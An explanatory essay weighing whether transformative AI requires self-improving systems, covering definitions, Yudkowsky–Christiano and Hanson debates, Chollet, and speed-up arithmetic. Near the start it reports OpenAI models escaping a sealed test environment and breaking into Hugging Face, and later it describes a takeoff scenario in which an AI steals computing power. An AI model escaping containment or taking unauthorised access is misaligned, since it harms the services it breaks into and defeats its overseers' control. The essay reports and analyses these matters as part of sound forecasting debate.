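# Does near-term transformative AI depend on self-improving systems?

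## What exactly is in dispute?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Transformative AI is AI that changes society or the economy on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some people who expect transformative AI within years expect recursive self-improvement to bring it about. Some sceptics reply that these forecasts are baseless because no AI can yet improve itself. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, because they use the same terms to mean different things.

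### The exchange of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied at the end of the month in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They say that in a singularity a system repeatedly improves itself and machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and they find neither in the systems that OpenAI sells.

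Riemer and Peter argue from how large language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, work that they don't improve themselves. A model learns from vast amounts of text during training. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, then stay the same while people use it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face had the same weights before and after the break-in. To make a smarter model, people have to start another training run, with fresh data and tens of thousands of chips. Riemer and Peter grant that models generate training data, tune prompts and write some of the software around themselves, but they don't count this as self-improvement because a human started each of those loops.

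The point about fixed weights is correct but less decisive than it seems, because a model that never changes can still help build its successor, and most forecasters have that kind of improvement in mind. The point about who starts the loop is harder to dismiss. The University of Sydney researchers reject the comparison with human intelligence, arguing that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. That may well be right, but it doesn't undermine a threshold based on work, because a laboratory can test whether it can do without its own researchers without ranking intelligence at all.

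Others interpreted Altman's sentence differently. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took him to mean that the technology can now improve itself. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself, and he saw neither in the Hugging Face break-in. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor quoted in Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*, defines it as AI transforming civilisation in ways nobody can control or predict. He regards recursive self-improvement as the most likely way of getting there, but not as part of the definition. Altman's own version, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, is a gradual change that begins while people remain in control and daily life still looks normal.

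### How a model gets better

AI research at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs in a cycle. Someone has an idea, such as a different layout for the network, a better filter for the training text, or a new type of practice problem, and someone turns it into code. Someone then tests it in an experiment, usually on a model much smaller than the one the company plans to sell, and someone judges whether the gain is real and will hold at full size. Changes that pass go into a large training run, which produces the next model.

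Much of this work goes into algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power ("compute") needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method matches last year's performance with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Finding such methods also takes a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while the other 90 per cent went into experiments, meaning runs that did not directly shape the weights of a public product.

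AI can take over some parts of this cycle without taking over the rest. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement and sorts them partly by who checks the result. In nearly all of them, changes are judged automatically, for example by a suite of software tests, and people audit the outcome. In the others, either a person reviews every change or no human checks at all. The survey also repeats Anthropic's statement that by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code the company merged, while choosing which problems to work on remained a bottleneck. This does not mean Claude was doing 80 per cent of the research, because writing code is only one step in the cycle. Even if code could be written instantly, experiments would still have to wait for chips, and a lab could still spend a month testing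 a bad idea.

### Words with several meanings

People disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, wrote a short note on the question in a personal capacity. They found agreement only that models' capabilities feed back into the improvement of models. Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk use the phrase for any such feedback. Another writer, Lambert, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for Anthropic, reserve it for a fully autonomous process. Whitfill and Cunningham gave up on using it as a technical term.

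Whether recursive self-improvement has begun can depend on how the term is defined. It clearly has in the loosest sense, but it hasn't in the strictest sense, as Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026. Clark has used both senses. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), which collects definitions from nearly thirty publications, quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI labs compounds. The broader sense is more useful for an argument about dependence because it leaves open whether people must be out of the process.

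The term "singularity" is used even less consistently. Riemer and Peter credit the writer Vernor Vinge with a definition that includes self-improvement, but Vinge's 1993 description, as Cunningham quotes it, is about prediction: "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules." This is the ordinary sense of the word, a point beyond which technological change is too fast or too strange to foresee. The economist William Nordhaus instead defined it as the point where economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used it in a mathematical sense, to mean growth without bound in finite time. A quantity equal to 1/(10 − t), with t in years, grows this way. It reaches 1 after nine years, 10 after 9.9 years and 100 after 9.99, and has no finite value at year ten.

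"Intelligence explosion" usually means very rapid growth in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. An economist who doubts an intelligence explosion in this strict sense may still expect AI to improve at a speed most people would call explosive.

### Three thresholds

Behind the vocabulary lie three events that people tend to treat as one.

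One threshold is the full automation of AI research, when AI systems can develop their successors without human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues use a related term, automatability, which also requires the AI to match human researchers at the same cost. They distinguish being able to automate research from actually doing so, since a company might keep its staff for legal reasons or out of habit. AI systems could also manage without humans to different degrees. In a passage that Cunningham reprints, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra distinguishes three cases: a sector that could barely keep going if the humans left, one that would lose more by removing its AIs than its people, and one that would speed up if the humans left. On a literal reading, a laboratory in the first case has passed the threshold, even though it would work more slowly than it did with human researchers.

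Another is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. This happens only if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by more than 1%, counting every route by which efficiency feeds back.

The remaining threshold is an effect on the world large enough to count as transformative. There is no agreed measure of this, but economists tend to use growth rates. In a 2021 report that Cunningham quotes, Tom Davidson defined "explosive growth" as gross world product growing by more than 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the world economy would double in under three years. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson estimated that it was doubling about every 15 years.

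A hypothetical company, Alder, illustrates how these can differ. It has 1,000 researchers, and the efficiency of its methods doubles every six months.

Suppose Alder builds a system that can do every research job as well as its staff and at the same cost, and the system replaces them all. Alder's research is now fully automated, but its progress is slowing because the easy ideas have already been found. The next doubling takes eight months and the one after that takes eleven, and Alder's customers get a somewhat better assistant.

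Suppose the system is poor at choosing experiments, so Alder keeps 200 people to do that. The AI does everything else, and each version does it better than the last. With no new staff or chips, the doublings take six months, then five, then four. This acceleration is self-sustaining even though people are still indispensable, at least until those 200 become the bottleneck. It also need not change the economy much. The gains may be confined to things a computer can check, such as faster code and mathematical proofs, while the system stays bad at running a warehouse.

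Or suppose Alder never uses AI in its research. As ideas get harder to find, the company hires more researchers and buys more chips every year to keep the doublings at six months. After enough years the product can do most office work, other firms adopt it, and world output starts to grow by 30 per cent a year. That is a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and Alder has crossed neither of the thresholds that concern research.

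Alder's first two histories have serious backing. Cunningham and colleagues show in their models that full automation need not lead to an explosion if returns diminish or some input runs short. They also think that, in the near term, self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow, easily checked abilities than in the broad abilities that the economy pays for. The thresholds are still linked in practice. A system that can do all AI research can probably do much other work too, and a company whose product transforms the economy will have money for chips. But the example shows that evidence for one threshold can't simply be cited as evidence for another.

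Forecasters have begun to specify which event an AI "timeline" refers to. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, lists the time until some system has a given capability, the time until an impact on the physical world, and the time until AI has taken over AI research with humans "functionally out of the loop". A date for one of these can't be used as a date for the others.

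### Four claims about dependence

The claim that near-term transformative AI depends on self-improving systems could mean that such a system must already exist, and that until it does, progress in AI is little evidence of what is coming. The University of Sydney article can be used to support this argument, although Riemer and Peter dispute a description of the present and make no forecast. Going from "not yet" to "not soon" requires the further premise that nothing observable today indicates when a self-improving system will arrive.

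A milder claim is that the forecast only requires a self-improving system to arrive in time, so the absence of one today is no objection. Patel (2026) appears to reason this way in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, where he ties his expectation of superintelligence by 2030 to recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz holds that an AI able to take over AI research would quickly lead to one able to do all white-collar work. A critic of the milder claim has to show that the self-improving system is a long way off, or that its progress would stall once it existed.

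Another view is that self-improvement isn't required, but that partial feedback, in which AI helps with AI research, still brings the date forward. On this view, self-improvement need not begin at a particular moment, and Mowshowitz himself calls it "not technically one singular moment". If transformative AI were ten years away at the pace researchers would manage unaided, AI assistance that made capabilities advance 1.25 times as fast throughout would cut the wait to eight years, and doubling the pace would cut it to five. This multiple is the research speed-up. It differs from uplift, which is how much more productive AI makes an individual researcher or engineer. Uplift tends to be larger because research also needs experiments, and chips don't run any faster when an engineer works twice as fast.

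The boldest claim is that the feedback is unnecessary. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that steady progress at the current rate will make AI superhuman in most domains within "a fairly small number of years", with or without an intelligence explosion. He asserts this more than he demonstrates it, giving no date and relying on a trend continuing. If he is right, a self-improving system doesn't have to arrive first, but partial feedback could still hasten the date, so a measured research speed-up can't refute him. Such a speed-up might even explain part of the steady trend he extrapolates, in which case his forecast already includes some feedback.

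His argument doesn't exclude another kind of feedback, in which sales of AI pay for chips, more chips make AI better, and better AI sells more. Cunningham and colleagues model this economic loop separately from the research loop, and it can operate even if human researchers design every experiment. Someone who thinks transformative AI can arrive without self-improving systems may still be relying on the economic loop.

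## Why might progress not count until a system can improve itself?

Someone can see AI systems improve every year and still believe that a singularity is no closer. Most of the reasoning for this view comes from three people who themselves expected a singularity.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His machine would mainly design other machines, and he mentioned only in passing that it might also improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

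Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treated superhuman intelligence as essential to the singularity. He thought such minds would drive progress by creating still smarter minds, on ever shorter time scales. Without them, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed, and there would be no singularity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, was more specific and said the machine would work on its own code. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) has a section on "seed AI", a term he coined. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, a reference entry on a forum popular with his readers, defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. Such an AI might start with very little intelligence and pass the human level after many rounds. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how quickly an AI could improve its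 own abilities. Yudkowsky pictured an AI that inspects its own code with more skill than its programmers had and fixes flaws they missed. The resulting smarter AI then repeats the process.

None of the three wrote out the argument below. It arranges their claims in the order a sceptic about present progress would need:

1. Designing AI is an intellectual task, so an AI that is good enough at intellectual tasks can design a better AI.
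2. Once an AI can do that, each generation improves on the last, and capability soon goes far beyond the human level.
3. Until then, improvements don't compound. AI gets better only as fast as people make it better.
4. A system that can't improve itself differs in kind from one that can, so progress among the former is no evidence of when the latter will arrive.

Conclusion: until a self-improving system exists, progress in AI is no reason to expect a singularity soon.

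Good began this argument, but he moved quickly from "can design a better machine" to "explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, stated the missing assumption that, within some class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. That may be false. J. S. Hall points out that if humans can eventually build an AI equal to themselves, that AI can build another equal, but it doesn't follow that either can improve without limit. This is a fair objection to an unbounded explosion, but a weaker one to a forecast of transformative AI, because a system could stop improving well above the human level and still transform the economy.

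### The pile in the rackets court

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used nuclear fission to illustrate the idea that progress compounds only after it passes a threshold. He described the first reactor that humans built, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi and his team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it, which releases more neutrons that can split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron brings about is called k. Every chain of fissions eventually dies out if k is below one, but the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above one.

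The team kept k down with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Each time they pulled a rod out another six inches, the neutron level rose and then leveled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the level would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

Yudkowsky described three scenarios for AI. With k below one, each gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power. People might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find it wasn't worth the money. With k slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up an economy whose growth already compounds. With k well above one, an AI rewrites its software or buys or steals more computing power, and uses each gain to make the next without waiting for anyone to build a chip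 factory.

Yudkowsky added that he wasn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. He based his case for a high k on other evidence, such as human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence don't seem to have become drastically harder to find. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

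He was also less sure that nothing happens below the threshold than a sceptic needs to be. He described the possibility that an AI of less than human ability would be about as useful for improving itself as mice would be for redesigning mice. Human computer scientists would then have to do nearly all the work until the AI could compete with them. But he also allowed that an AI might be worse than human computer scientists at designing improvements and make up for it by trying far more of them.

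He also thought the threshold was lower than Good's. His median guess was somewhere between an improved optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) and a von Neumann who could think faster and along many lines at once. An AI that was excellent at computer science might reach the threshold even if it was hopeless at charming people, so on this view it would be a mistake to wait for a machine that beats humans at everything.

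### The same threshold, used in opposite ways

If improvements don't compound below the threshold, a sceptic can argue that a better chatbot doesn't bring transformative AI any closer. Someone who fears a sudden jump can start from the same belief. Vinge expected the triggering event to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, and imagined one of them protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic!"

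Yudkowsky drew a similar warning from the Chicago pile. About 0.6 per cent of its neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so they limited how fast it could grow. Had k been 1.0006 for the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this because he understood the physics of the pile. A team that kept stacking bricks and assumed the trend would continue could have caused a disaster. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers understand intelligence much less well than Fermi understood neutrons.

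If progress below the self-improvement threshold is no evidence about timing, as both sides assume, then a year of impressive models doesn't show whether the jump is near or far away. Sceptics who put it decades off and people who expect it next year must both be basing their dates on something other than that progress.

### Does a difference in kind hide the date?

I. J. Good wrote as if progress would count before machines could improve themselves. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Until then, he thought, the best intellectual work would probably come from people and machines working closely together, and he expected the results achieved by about 1980 to attract large grants for further work. He also guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, they could probably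 build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He said people should see symptoms beforehand, such as the automation of higher and higher-level jobs. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware progress to begin leveling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work.

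Yudkowsky treated each advance as a draw from an urn. Researchers keep building systems that are cleverer than any earlier system with the same breadth of search, or that search more widely than any earlier system that was equally clever. None has set off an intelligence explosion, so the chance that the next one will is much less than half. The chance that one will in the coming decades is much higher. On that reasoning, how fast researchers build these systems does affect when an explosion happens.

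Good's predicted date for an ultraintelligent machine was wrong. He reasoned partly from how many pulses a second a computer could manage and how many neurons and connections a brain has. Computers did become very fast, but no ultraintelligent machine appeared. His mistake is a reason to be careful about which signs of progress to trust, though it doesn't show that none can be trusted.

Progress might not count until a system can improve itself because self-improvement may require several capabilities at once, just as a bridge with one span missing carries no traffic. On this view, a system missing one capability is as unable to improve itself as a system missing ten, and a system with all of them is different in kind from both. Counting the capabilities achieved so far could still give a reasonable estimate of when self-improvement will arrive. That estimate would be wrong if nobody knows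 how many capabilities are needed, or if researchers are developing the wrong ones.

Fermi could measure his progress by counting layers of bricks, because he had calculated that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th. The neutron count alone would have been a poor guide to someone without his theory. AI researchers have no such calculation, but the share of AI research that a system can do is surely closer to a count of layers than its score on a general knowledge test is. A difference in kind makes the date uncertain, but it makes present progress irrelevant only if today's systems lack something that more work of the same sort won't supply. A sceptic who believes this has to say what is missing.

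### Self-reference as the missing capacity

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a specific candidate for this threshold. It starts from von Neumann's work in the late 1940s on how a machine could build a copy of itself. Ordinary machines make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. Von Neumann concluded that there must be a critical size below which each machine builds a simpler one and the line degenerates, and above which machines can build equals or superiors and the process can become explosive. He never defined this size precisely, but he worked out that a self-reproducing machine needs both working machinery and a tape that holds a description of it.

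A program can contain its own description without paradox. The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that any program that takes another program's code as input has a version that behaves as if it had received its own code. A simple example is a quine, a program that prints its own source code without looking it up. Zhang and colleagues use the same technique to construct a program that simulates itself and picks out parts to change, an ability they call introspection. They prove that, under their definitions, complete self-modification requires the two-part design. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

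Current language models have only what the three researchers call quasi-introspection. The models can monitor their own reasoning to some extent, but there is no evidence that they have complete access to their own structure or the authority to change it. The researchers distinguish weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, from strong self-improvement, in which it gets better at improving, and they say no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind.

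People who discount progress until a system can improve itself cite evidence that attempts at self-improvement tend to stall. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answers, but the gains stop after a few rounds. Models without outside feedback often make their reasoning worse when they revise it. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites the code around its own model, relies on external benchmarks and on criteria that people designed. Training models on the output of earlier models can also reduce variety from one generation to the next.

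Zhang and colleagues call introspection only a "candidate necessary condition" within their formal setting, and they present their verdict on current models as an assessment of architecture that Kleene's theorem alone doesn't establish. AI research may not need introspection. Human researchers have improved language models for years without a description of their own brains, and without knowing what most of the weights in the previous model did. They had training code they could read and experiments that showed whether a change helped. No general procedure can tell them which changes are improvements either, so they run tests. The evidence about saturation is harder to dismiss, because a model that can't tell good changes from bad ones will waste its efforts. But that evidence mostly concerns systems working without outside checks, and AI laboratories have many such checks.

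### Which "self"?

Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He argues that a self-improvement loop is only as good as the automatic signal that replaces human judgement. Such signals are easiest to find in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers use these signals in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage of training that has a model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Salvaggio accepts that the resulting gains are real but denies that they show progress in the other abilities a model would need to improve itself.

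He also doubts that a closed loop would stay productive. AI agents often run as many copies of the same model, so they tend to settle on the same ideas, which he compares to microphone feedback. As evidence he describes an experiment that gave agents research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents had to design a study, run it and evaluate the results, and the human researchers then graded them. The agents coped with the engineering but did not respond to feedback or change course when an approach was clearly failing. Kirgis and colleagues, who published the experiment in July 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call it early evidence from two case studies, so it shows more about how agents fail than how often.

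Salvaggio uses what current agents can't do to question forecasts that recursive self-improvement is close. This is a better sceptical argument than the all-or-nothing one, which holds that progress doesn't count until a system can improve itself, but the two are incompatible. Salvaggio's argument works only if current agents are evidence about timing, in which case an agent that stopped making their mistakes would have to count as evidence too.

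The "self" in his question could also reasonably be a set of weights, a model together with the software around it, or a whole company. Yudkowsky considered a case in which many AI projects trade improvements, each machine gets nearly all its improvements from the others, and the whole population accelerates together. He thought a takeoff within one project was more likely, but said that Hanson's arguments had made him take the alternative more seriously. Similarly, the multiplication factor k in a nuclear chain reaction is a property of the whole pile, since no uranium atom sustains the reaction by itself. If the unit that improves is a company, its human researchers are part of the loop, and it no longer matters much whether any one program can improve itself.

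### Training a successor instead

Seed AI made sense for the programs people imagined around 2000, which had separate modules and code that a clever enough reader could revise. In deep learning, the method behind today's language models, training sets the weights, and an AI that examined its own weights would find no list of instructions to correct. Some of Yudkowsky's readers concluded that recursive self-improvement of the seed AI kind had little to do with neural networks. Self-rewriting had been the main reason to expect a sudden takeoff, so they were puzzled that others still expected one as confidently as before.

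Others replied that the weights are more like compiled code, the machine-readable form of a program, which programmers rarely edit by hand. The training program, the network design and the data are the equivalent of source code, and a model can work on all of these to produce a successor, as human researchers do. A model can also build tools, just as people, who are very bad at solving large logic puzzles in their heads, wrote computer programs that solve them. A few people thought an AI might learn to predict the effects of editing weights directly, much as AI has learned to predict how proteins fold. Critics answered that working out which way to change each weight takes about as much computation as ordinary training, so there would be little to gain.

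One objection is that a model with its own goals might not want to train a successor, because it couldn't be sure the successor would share them. Good had already come across a comic version in a science fiction story, where a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. The objection matters less while people decide which training runs happen.

Training successors returns the argument to Good's idea of machines designing other machines, but it makes a very fast takeoff less plausible. A program that edits its own code could perhaps test a new version within minutes, while a successor requires a new training run. Some of the people who made this point expected the path from human level to far beyond it to take years, possibly decades. Yudkowsky's most sudden scenario requires an AI that can reinvest each gain almost at once, and training runs would delay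 that. Delayed neutrons similarly slowed the chain reaction in Chicago to a doubling time of two minutes, but the reaction still sustained itself.

Thinking of self-improvement as training a successor, rather than rewriting oneself, also weakens the claim that AI improves only as fast as people improve it. Self-rewriting sounds like a single ability that a system either has or lacks, but training a successor involves many tasks, and a system can help with some of them long before it can do them all. There could still be a sudden change when AI takes over the last task that people do, which may well be the judgement that the agents in the NeurIPS experiment lacked. But someone waiting for a program that rewrites itself could miss that change entirely, because the process doesn't require such a program.

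## Why might partly automated research already count?

The argument that partial help with training a successor already counts depends on AI spending a long time as a useful but limited researcher, and on progress speeding up noticeably during that time. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be such a stage but thinks it could last only a month.

### The worse version comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the gradualist case in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Christiano argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is great at it, much as most technologies appear in a slightly worse version before the better one. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss the essay almost line by line in a transcript that quotes its main claims.

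The argument is partly economic. Christiano reasoned that if someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world, because the owner would collect six months of enormous profits. Developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so an ability as valuable as AI research shouldn't stay near zero and then suddenly become superhuman. A company will use a system that writes passable code long before it has one that can run its research programme.

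Human evolution looks like a counterexample to steady progress, because chimpanzees have brains very similar to human brains but have built far less. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful. Traits can change abruptly when nobody is trying to improve them, but they tend to improve steadily when people are paying for them, as they are for useful AI.

He called the result a "slow takeoff", though it isn't slow by ordinary standards. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, just short of the rate that Nordhaus called a singularity. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post.

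Economic output may be a poor measure of AI's early effects. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on the whole economy until it was close to transformative. Suppose AI produces 1 per cent of world output and that part quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. Total output then grows by 6 per cent in the first year, 14 per cent in the second and 42 per cent in the third, and it more than doubles in the fourth. This economy fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff even though AI's part grew at a constant rate. Looking inside the laboratories would be a better way to tell whether AI is speeding up research.

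### Tools that improve tools

Hanson defended a gradual view in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, ten years before Christiano's essay. In a post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he asks readers to imagine a company called UberTool. It plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve the set again, and continue in private until it can more or less take over the world. Hanson asks what would convince an investor to fund it. He thought that tools often improve one another, but that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly.

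Hanson considered Douglas Engelbart the person who had come closest to trying the plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Hanson recounts in *Friendly Teams* that Engelbart's skilled team pioneered graphical interfaces and networked computers, and in 1968 introduced the world to the mouse, videoconferencing and email. It is hard to think of better tools to work on. Still, the team didn't outgrow the rest of the computer industry, and other organisations developed many of its ideas.

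This is only one case, and an imperfect test of what AI might do. A mouse and a word processor save a researcher some effort, but the researcher still has to do the thinking. A tool that did part of the thinking could give its owner a bigger advantage.

Hanson's broader reason for doubting UberTool was his view of intelligence. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, he thinks intelligence consists of many tools, most of them fairly specific, and that progress comes from many small improvements. He attributes human language and culture to several modest changes in the brain. If he is right, one clever change to an AI's design won't make it better at everything, and a firm will gain more by trading improvements with others than by hiding its own.

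Hanson therefore criticizes the idea of sudden, concentrated self-improvement rather than self-improvement in general. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the "local" explosion he doubts, in which a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds one big innovation in AI software, and the team and its AI then quickly pull ahead of everyone else. Hanson can reject this story and still expect AI tools to speed up the development of AI tools across a whole industry.

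Some recent writers think recursive improvement has begun. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler describes networks of AI capabilities that make research easier, with no single intelligence rewriting itself. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) cites FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to search for better algorithms. Some of these algorithms are then used in the infrastructure for developing AI. Both systems fit Hanson's picture quite well, since each improves particular pieces of software while others do the rest of the research.

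### Science as a feedback loop

If tools that improve tools count as recursive self-improvement, people have been doing it for centuries. François Chollet, who created the widely used deep learning library Keras, drew that conclusion in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He pointed out that better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, and that investors can use their profits to make more money. Science may be the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI, because scientists use their discoveries to build better instruments and make further discoveries.

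Yet Chollet thought science had advanced at a roughly constant pace, with physics making about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. When one part of a system gets better, another part becomes the bottleneck. Scientists have to study longer before they reach the frontier, their specialities get narrower, and coordination gets harder. He expected AI to contribute to this process without changing its character.

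Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He objected that world output has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks, because people find ways around them. He also argued that knowing something is a feedback loop isn't enough to know its speed, since a nuclear bomb is a feedback loop too. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had progressed linearly, but he blamed human bureaucracies and the limits of human brains. Each new scientist has to learn everything from scratch, he argued, whereas an AI could copy what another AI knows.

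Each of them chose the measure that suited his case. There is no agreed unit for progress in physics, so Chollet's straight line is largely a matter of judgement. World output is easier to measure, but it has grown partly because there are more people and more machines, so its growth doesn't show that existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more.

Chollet's comparison is still useful because it shows that feedback needn't produce acceleration. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert lists assumptions behind the stronger kind of recursive self-improvement. One is that the loop is closed, so models can keep producing further models. Another is that it amplifies itself, so each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last. Science as Chollet describes it satisfies the first assumption but not the second. AI research might turn out the same way, but the history of science is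 a weak guide. Science has so far improved the tools while the brains using them stayed much the same, and automating research would change that.

### A month or five years?

In his September 2021 comments on "Takeoff speeds", Yudkowsky didn't dispute that worse systems come before better ones, but he questioned how much we can learn from this. The gap could be five years or five days, and a precursor that contains nearly all the technology may have almost none of the effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes, for example, weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower than their successful one. Similarly, no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year before Bitcoin.

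Yudkowsky found Christiano's claim that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement especially weak. He argued that a tiny change can make a huge difference, as in the Chicago pile, the first nuclear reactor, where raising the neutron multiplication factor k from 0.999 to 1.001 greatly changes the output. He also noted that humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms. Based on that comparison, he guessed that mediocre self-improvement might precede great self-improvement by a month, or possibly an hour.

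Christiano's answer about chimpanzees didn't persuade him either. Humans got better at a huge range of things after fairly few genetic changes, so there must be designs that bring many abilities at once. Evolution produced one without any planning, and developers might find another before their more limited systems have had time to change the economy.

Yudkowsky's other main objection was that obstacles between an invention and its use would limit AI's effect on the economy. Designing a vaccine can take a day, he said, but approving and distributing it takes far longer, so an AI that designed vaccines in an hour would change little. An AI that could build houses would run into the laws that already stop people from building them. He expected world output to stay close to its trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore such obstacles, at which point he expected it to kill everyone.

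This is a good reason to doubt that useful AI will double world output in four years. It applies much less inside an AI company, which doesn't need a regulator's permission to let a model write training code. Yudkowsky's story of a sudden takeoff includes a stage of partly automated research. In it, a laboratory uses an AI on a dozen internal experiments, where it tentatively helps to build smaller AIs. Its successor is much better at the job, and the excited researchers give it ten times as much computing power. Christiano could accept every step and still ask why they all have to happen so quickly.

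Events since then seem to favour a longer stage. In 2021 Yudkowsky mentioned Codex, an OpenAI model that could already write code. Five years later, much longer than his month, people still chose most of the problems that AI systems worked on. He had once expected AI to be unusually good at programming, because human brains have no part that evolved for it. People on Christiano's side of the argument replied that coding models had improved at roughly the same pace as AI in other fields, and used much the same tools as human programmers. But Yudkowsky could say that writing code to order isn't yet mediocre self-improvement, and that his month begins when an AI can design a better AI.

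### How much does a partial share buy?

Suppose a piece of research takes people 100 hours. If an AI takes over half the work and does it ten times as fast, that half takes 5 hours instead of 50. People still spend 50 hours on the other half, so the research takes 55 hours, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

More generally, let f be the share of the work that AI does, measured by how long people used to spend on it, and let s be how many times faster the AI does that share. If the rest takes as long as before, then

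speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

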